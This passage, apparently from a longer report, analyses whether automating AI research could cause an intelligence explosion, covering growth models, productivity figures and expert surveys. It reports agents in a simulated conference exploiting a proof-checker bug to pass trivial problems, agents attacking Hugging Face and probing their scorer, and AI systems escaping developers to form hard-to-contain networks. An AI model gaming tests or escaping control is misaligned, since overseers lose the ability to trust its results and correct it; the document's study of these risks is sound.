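*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models several research sectors that help one another. In such a model, feedback loops that are too weak to sustain acceleration separately can sustain it together. Suppose that a 1 per cent improvement in either software or chips raises the yearly gains in that sector by 0.7 per cent and in the other by 0.4 per cent. Neither sector can sustain acceleration alone, because its gains would grow more slowly than its level. But if both improve by 1 per cent, the yearly gains in each rise by 1.1 per cent, and growth accelerates.

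In a second feedback loop, higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assumed full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors, and growth became infinite within six years. They also found that bottlenecks don't prevent this if the automation of tasks advances fast enough.

The simulation is the best theoretical support for including industry in the scenario, because a small amount of automation outside software adds a lot to the feedback. But it starts with full automation of software research, which no company has achieved. The feedback also comes from machines doing research and producing things, so the simulation doesn't show that connecting them would have the same effect. Trammell and Korinek's review of the economics of advanced AI supports the weak reading. They conclude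 that machines able to build more machines would greatly speed up economic growth even without automated research, while automated research alone might not transform growth.

The financial loop already works inside AI companies, whose revenue has grown about threefold a year. But investors still provide much of the money, so spending depends on what they expect AI to earn. The wider economy has contributed less. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

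### Is the loop already strong enough?

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its engineers once wrote all their code by hand, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and later let agents edit whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI* repeats the company's claims that its AI model, Claude, writes 80 per cent of the company's code and that each person produces eight times as much code as before. The number of lines a company writes is a poor measure of how much it discovers. If programming were half of all research work and became eight times as fast, research as a whole would be only about 1.8 times as fast.

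Most other measurements also come from the companies themselves or from workers' estimates of their own productivity.

| Measurement | Result | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity of Anthropic's technical staff | About 4 times as high with Claude | Staff estimates, published by Anthropic |
| Productivity of technical workers more generally | 1.4 to 2 times as high with AI | Workers' estimates in a METR survey |
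| Claude's research decisions against those of people | Claude better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for models of 2025 | Anthropic's own test |
| Share of OpenAI's research compute that runs coding agents and similar tools | Up 100-fold in six months | OpenAI |
| Daily spending on coding agents by OpenAI's median researcher | From almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |

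The daily spending figure comes from a chart that Willison (2026) discusses. He suspects that the steep rise in late July began when staff gained access to the model that became GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI must expect a return on this spending, but both of its figures measure research inputs rather than results. An older result from Google DeepMind measures the outcome directly. Whitfill and Wu report that its AlphaEvolve system found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1 per cent. At the normal rate of threefold a year, software improves that much in about three days.

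Cunningham and colleagues combine such figures into a test of whether the loop sustains itself. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition has three factors:

return to research × extra research effort per index point × index points per unit of software progress > 1

The return to research, λ/β, is put at 1. The last factor is estimated from past models at about 6.5. Each point on the index therefore has to raise research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent.

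Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made engineers faster at all. If AI has since made them four times as productive, their productivity has risen by about 9 per cent per point. That is less than 15 per cent per point, which would have required a roughly ninefold increase. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is currently too weak to sustain itself but seems to be getting stronger.

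They call the calculation very rough, and its result depends heavily on the estimate of software progress. If software improves tenfold a year instead of threefold and nothing else changes, the required gain falls to about 7 per cent per point, below the estimated 9. But they think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A twofold increase, the top of METR's range, would mean only about 4 per cent per point. Labour is also only one part of research effort, so a gain in engineers' productivity overstates the gain in total effort.

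AI may also speed up only some parts of its own development. Suppose training a model has two steps that cost the same, and AI agents find ways to make one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, and further work on that step can save little more. In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such agents to robots that pick the low-hanging fruit in an apple harvest, because the agents have so far mostly found the easier improvements. A company could see very fast progress for a few months and then have to wait for ideas that its agents can't find.

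### Telling real improvements from false ones

Self-improvement also requires a way to recognise which changes are improvements. Suppose AI researchers propose 1,000 changes to a model, of which 10 help. A test that accepts all 10 but also passes 2 per cent of the others lets through about 20 useless changes. About two thirds of the accepted changes are therefore useless. Adding more AI researchers doesn't alter that proportion, and it rises as real improvements become rarer.

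AI systems that search hard for a high score can also find flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues describe a simulated conference where agents had to prove increasingly difficult mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered that a bug in the automatic proof checker let it replace a problem with a trivial one. The trick spread quickly, and other agents used it on more unsolved problems. Some agents objected, tried to alert the organisers and finally staged a boycott, but they had no power to stop the cheating. Communication made this group better at exploiting the test, much as it helped the agents that attacked Hugging Face to look for clues about their scorer.

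The problem becomes harder above the human level, where people can no longer supply better answers for comparison. One option is to automate the tests too, since AI systems could set problems for one another or compete in zero-sum games. Another is to use open-ended goals such as scientific progress, which are harder to fake but give slow and infrequent feedback. Genewein and colleagues consider both promising, but nobody has yet turned either into a practical test. In the conference example, the objectors might also have contained the cheating if they could have punished it or called in the experimenters.

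Some improvements are much easier to check than others. A developer can measure how fast a program runs, or how much compute a model needs to reach a given score. For this reason, Cunningham and colleagues think that acceleration in narrow skills, such as programming and mathematics, is more likely in the near term than acceleration across all abilities. The systems might become far better at improving AI software without becoming much better at running a hospital or negotiating a contract. A narrow acceleration therefore wouldn't produce superintelligence unless it led to methods that also work elsewhere. Broad abilities may lag partly because of a lack of data. If so, industrial data could help with some of the missing practical skills, provided that what the systems learn carries over to other work.

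### What communication alone could change

In the growth model, the simplest effect of communication is a one-time increase in research input. Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.8, so progress gradually slows, and that better communication doubles R at every level of software. Progress becomes about 1.5 times as fast. This gives the network a useful head start, but λ/β is still 0.75, so progress is not self-sustaining. It keeps slowing and returns to its old pace once software has improved eightfold.

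Communication could have a more lasting effect by reducing duplicated work, which would raise λ. If β were 0.7 and better coordination raised λ from 0.6 to 0.8, λ/β would rise from 0.86 to 1.14, and progress would speed up instead of slowing down. This is the best argument for the strong reading in these models. However, nobody has measured how communication between AI researchers affects λ, and larger groups also spend more effort on coordination. A single laboratory can already let its own agents share everything, so a wider network would raise λ further only if it reduced duplication between organisations.

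When compute is scarce, making AI researchers more productive adds little. Suppose σ is 0.5 and the network already has ten times the original research labour. If communication doubles the productivity of that labour, research input rises by only about 5 per cent. Sharing experimental results would help more. If half of all experiments repeat another company's work, a shared record could have the same effect as doubling the compute supply, raising the limit on research input from 2 to 4. But this is a one-time gain, and competitors have strong reasons to keep their results secret.

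Communication would therefore decide the outcome, as the strong reading requires, only if self-improvement were already close to sustaining itself and separate organisations could supply what was missing by sharing their work. If software research can sustain its own acceleration on existing chips, a single laboratory with a large data centre could start the process without a network of factories. If the returns are far too low, a one-off gain from communication won't make up for them.

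## Expert surveys and forecasts

The key numbers in the economic models are too uncertain to settle the question, so forecasters also rely on expert judgement. In the oldest relevant survey, *The Future of the Internet II*, Anderson and Rainie (2006) asked 742 internet specialists whether they agreed with seven scenarios for 2020. In one, intelligent agents and distributed control would almost entirely replace people in activities such as surveillance and security. "Technology beyond our control" would create dangers that nobody recognised until they were irreversible, and change would keep accelerating. Forty-two per cent of respondents agreed with this scenario, 54 per cent disagreed and 4 per cent gave no answer.

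The respondents answered online between November 2005 and April 2006. The researchers invited known experts and members of internet organisations, who could pass the invitation on to colleagues. The sample was therefore not random, and the percentages describe only the people who replied.

Many who disagreed were engineers, and they generally expected designers to keep control of what they built. According to the Pew Research Center, which published the survey, Internet Society chairman Fred Baker wrote that no computer would be completely out of control until it could stop people from pulling its plug. Those who agreed often worried about complexity. The writer Howard Rheingold pointed out that power grids were already too complex to control predictably at all times.

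The scenario combined several predictions, so respondents who expected the automation but thought people could reverse it had to accept or reject them all together. It is also hard to tell whether the prediction came true, because the danger could have existed in 2020 without anyone recognising it. The survey is now mainly useful as a record of what worried internet specialists at the time.

### When researchers expect human-level AI

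Later surveys ask AI researchers to estimate dates. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, runs the longest series. It asks when there will be a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts ran the fourth round in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

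| Survey round | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 |

The dates come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report. For the latest round, AI Impacts invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023, and about a tenth replied. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because these companies now publish less there.

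AI Impacts also asked when machines could take over every occupation. The answer was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every task. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation too. The gap suggests that the wording strongly influences the answers, though AI Impacts doesn't know why the gap is so large. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year, such as a 20 per cent chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80 per cent chance by 2103.

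Who is surveyed also matters. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them early in AI careers. Half of the group expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that even surveys of established researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their field.

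None of these dates is a forecast for AGI as defined here. High-level machine intelligence requires much more than AGI because it covers every task, including physical ones, so researchers who expect it in 2042 may expect AGI years earlier. But high-level machine intelligence wouldn't necessarily be superintelligence, because it is measured against individual workers rather than large groups of experts.

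The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of experts, along with "superforecasters", most of whom qualified by ranking in the top 2 per cent for accuracy in a forecasting tournament (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their answers from April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Under the institute's definition, an AGI must outperform 90 per cent of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

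*Introducing LEAP*, which reports an earlier result from the same panel, says that the average expert saw a 23 per cent chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, in which AI outcompetes any software engineer and finds new cures for cancer. A reader objected that this misreports the experts' answers.

The most recent poll, conducted by the news site Cybernews in October 2026, asked 103 researchers who had published on AI directly about superintelligence. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian press report, 22.3 per cent thought AGI already existed and 24.3 per cent expected it within two years. Just over half thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. Only 5.9 per cent, or about six people, thought superintelligence existed, and 20.6 per cent expected it in six to ten years. With so few respondents, even a random sample could easily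 be off by eight percentage points on the share who believe AGI exists.

### Forecasts of an intelligence explosion

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence. Many also doubted that progress would suddenly accelerate. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 AI Impacts survey, in which researchers judged the argument that, if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times as fast within five years. Twelve per cent thought the argument quite likely to be broadly correct, 17 per cent thought it likely, and half thought it unlikely or quite unlikely.

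*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 leading researchers, held in August and September 2025. Twenty called automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who see more of the newest systems but also have a stronger incentive to believe in them. The interviews give a good idea of the arguments, but 25 people are too few to show how common each view is.

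By October 2026, 26.2 per cent of respondents in the Cybernews poll thought that recursive self-improvement already existed, a larger share than thought AGI did. The poll defined recursive self-improvement as a system helping to create a better version of itself, which can then continue the process with little human help. A company could arguably meet that definition long before the process sustained its own acceleration, so the result doesn't contradict Cunningham and colleagues' finding that the feedback is still too weak for that.

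Some forecasters use models as well as their own judgement. The AI Futures Project predicts when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August 2026, it moved its forecasts slightly earlier. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the project's November update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". This is a bold forecast from one small group, and the surveys don't suggest that most researchers share it.

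*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. The paper has 22 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. It says that AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects lasting months.

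They call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and mixed, and give no overall probability. Their case relies partly on estimates that the return to research is between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. A return above 1 means acceleration, but the uncertainty range extends below 1 in two of the areas. They follow Cunningham and colleagues on whether today's productivity gains are large enough.

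Chan and colleagues expect AI-driven advances in chips and robotics to make an intelligence explosion more likely, but they focus on software, where feedback is faster than in hardware. They estimate that one developer's existing chips could run the equivalent of at least two million top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at today's running costs. A single company might therefore have enough AI researchers without connecting to anyone else's systems. The paper discusses networks as a danger, since AI systems that escape their developers might form networks that people find hard to contain.

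### A question missing from the surveys

None of these surveys included a question about whether superintelligence could arise from a network of AGI systems or from their connections to industrial machines. The Pew scenario comes closest, but it concerned human control rather than intelligence. In a more recent study by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts assessed 24 kinds of AI risk. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* quotes one of them on the difficulty of oversight, saying that if 100 or 200 agents were linked together, "no one would know what was going on".

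The surveys therefore can't show whether experts accept or reject the scenario. A researcher who expects superintelligence by 2035 may expect it to come from one very large model, and a researcher who doubts it may never have considered a network. The answers on high-level machine intelligence are some evidence about the nodes premise but almost none about access, because AI Impacts tells respondents to ["Think feasibility, not adoption"], which means ignoring whether anyone would let the machines do the work.

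### Combining the premises

Without a direct survey, a forecaster can estimate the probability of the full scenario from its six premises. The rule is

P(all six) = P(nodes) × P(communication | nodes) × P(data | nodes and communication) × …

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor is the chance that a premise holds if all the earlier ones do. If the nodes premise holds and each of the other five factors is 0.7, the chance that the rest of the scenario holds is 0.7⁵, or about 0.17. If each factor is 0.9, it is about 0.59. Two forecasters can therefore differ fairly little on every premise and still disagree about whether the scenario is likely. If both give the nodes premise only an even chance of holding by some date, their estimates for the whole scenario for that date fall to about 0.08 and 0.30.

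It is easy to use the wrong numbers in this formula. People often judge each premise separately and then multiply the results as if the premises were independent. Suppose AGI systems have an even chance of being adaptable or brittle. If they are adaptable, each of the five premises has a 0.9 chance, and if they are brittle, each has a 0.5 chance. Every premise then has an overall chance of 0.7, but the chance that all five hold is

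½ × 0.9⁵ + ½ × 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.31

This is almost twice the 0.17 from simple multiplication. Multiplication can also give too high a figure, for example if learning from factories makes feedback slower. If five premises each have a 0.7 chance of being true, the chance that all five are true can be anywhere from 0 to 0.7, depending on how they are related.

Forecasters can avoid this mistake by asking conditional questions, such as how likely owners would be to give groups of AGI systems access to machines if those groups outperformed a single system with equal compute. METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute tried this format in a pilot, asking 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how much AI progress would accelerate under several hypothetical conditions.

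The product also covers only one route to superintelligence. Genewein and colleagues say that their four routes can operate at the same time. If the network has a 0.17 chance of producing superintelligence, all other routes together have a 0.4 chance, and the two are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.83 × 0.6, or about 0.50. A low figure for the network therefore doesn't make superintelligence unlikely. However, another route could produce it before the network does. If a laboratory did so in half of the cases where the network would have succeeded, the chance that the network was the original cause would fall to about 0.08.

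A single premise can also be met in several ways. If factory owners refused to give a network access to their machines, it might still get data and control through the manufacturers. If the probability that owners grant access is 0.6, and another route works in a quarter of the remaining cases, the probability of access is 0.7, so a forecaster who considered only the owners would underestimate it.

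Splitting a premise into more steps can also distort the result. A premise with a probability of 0.7 could consist of three steps with a probability of about 0.89 each. But people are often reluctant to give high probabilities, and someone who gave each step 0.8 would get only 0.51 for the premise. If they did this for all five premises, the combined probability would fall from 0.17 to about 0.04, even though the scenario was the same. It helps to also estimate the probability of the whole scenario directly, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

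### Deliberate slowdown

A forecaster can also make the scenario look too likely by leaving out a condition. The six premises don't include the possibility that companies or governments deliberately slow AI down. If there is a 0.2 chance that they do so for long enough to prevent the scenario by the forecast date, the estimate falls from 0.17 to about 0.13.

In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI described a two-week pause in some of the training of its latest models. It paused training again in September 2026, according to the Associated Press. A Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr reports that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, was open to slowing down and that Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, publicly called for it. A pause of a few weeks hardly affects a forecast for 2035, but if all progress stopped for two years, the forecast for 2035 would be roughly the same as the earlier forecast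 for 2033.

Many researchers would welcome slower AI development, but others disagree. When AI Impacts asked in 2024 which pace would make respondents most optimistic, 34 per cent chose a slower one and 34 per cent a faster one, according to Portfolio. Almost 40 per cent of the researchers in the Cybernews poll wanted to slow the most advanced systems. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) puts the combined share for slowing or stopping at more than half. These figures reflect preferences rather than predictions, and most of the respondents don't decide what the companies do.

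A slowdown isn't independent of the other premises either. The attack on Hugging Face suggested that AI agents could cooperate on a large scale, and led to one of OpenAI's pauses. Networks that work better are more likely to cause incidents that make people stop them. But a pause that covered only the training of new models would leave factories free to connect the systems they already had. Laboratories would fall behind schedule while the industrial network kept growing, which could make the network's contribution relatively more important.
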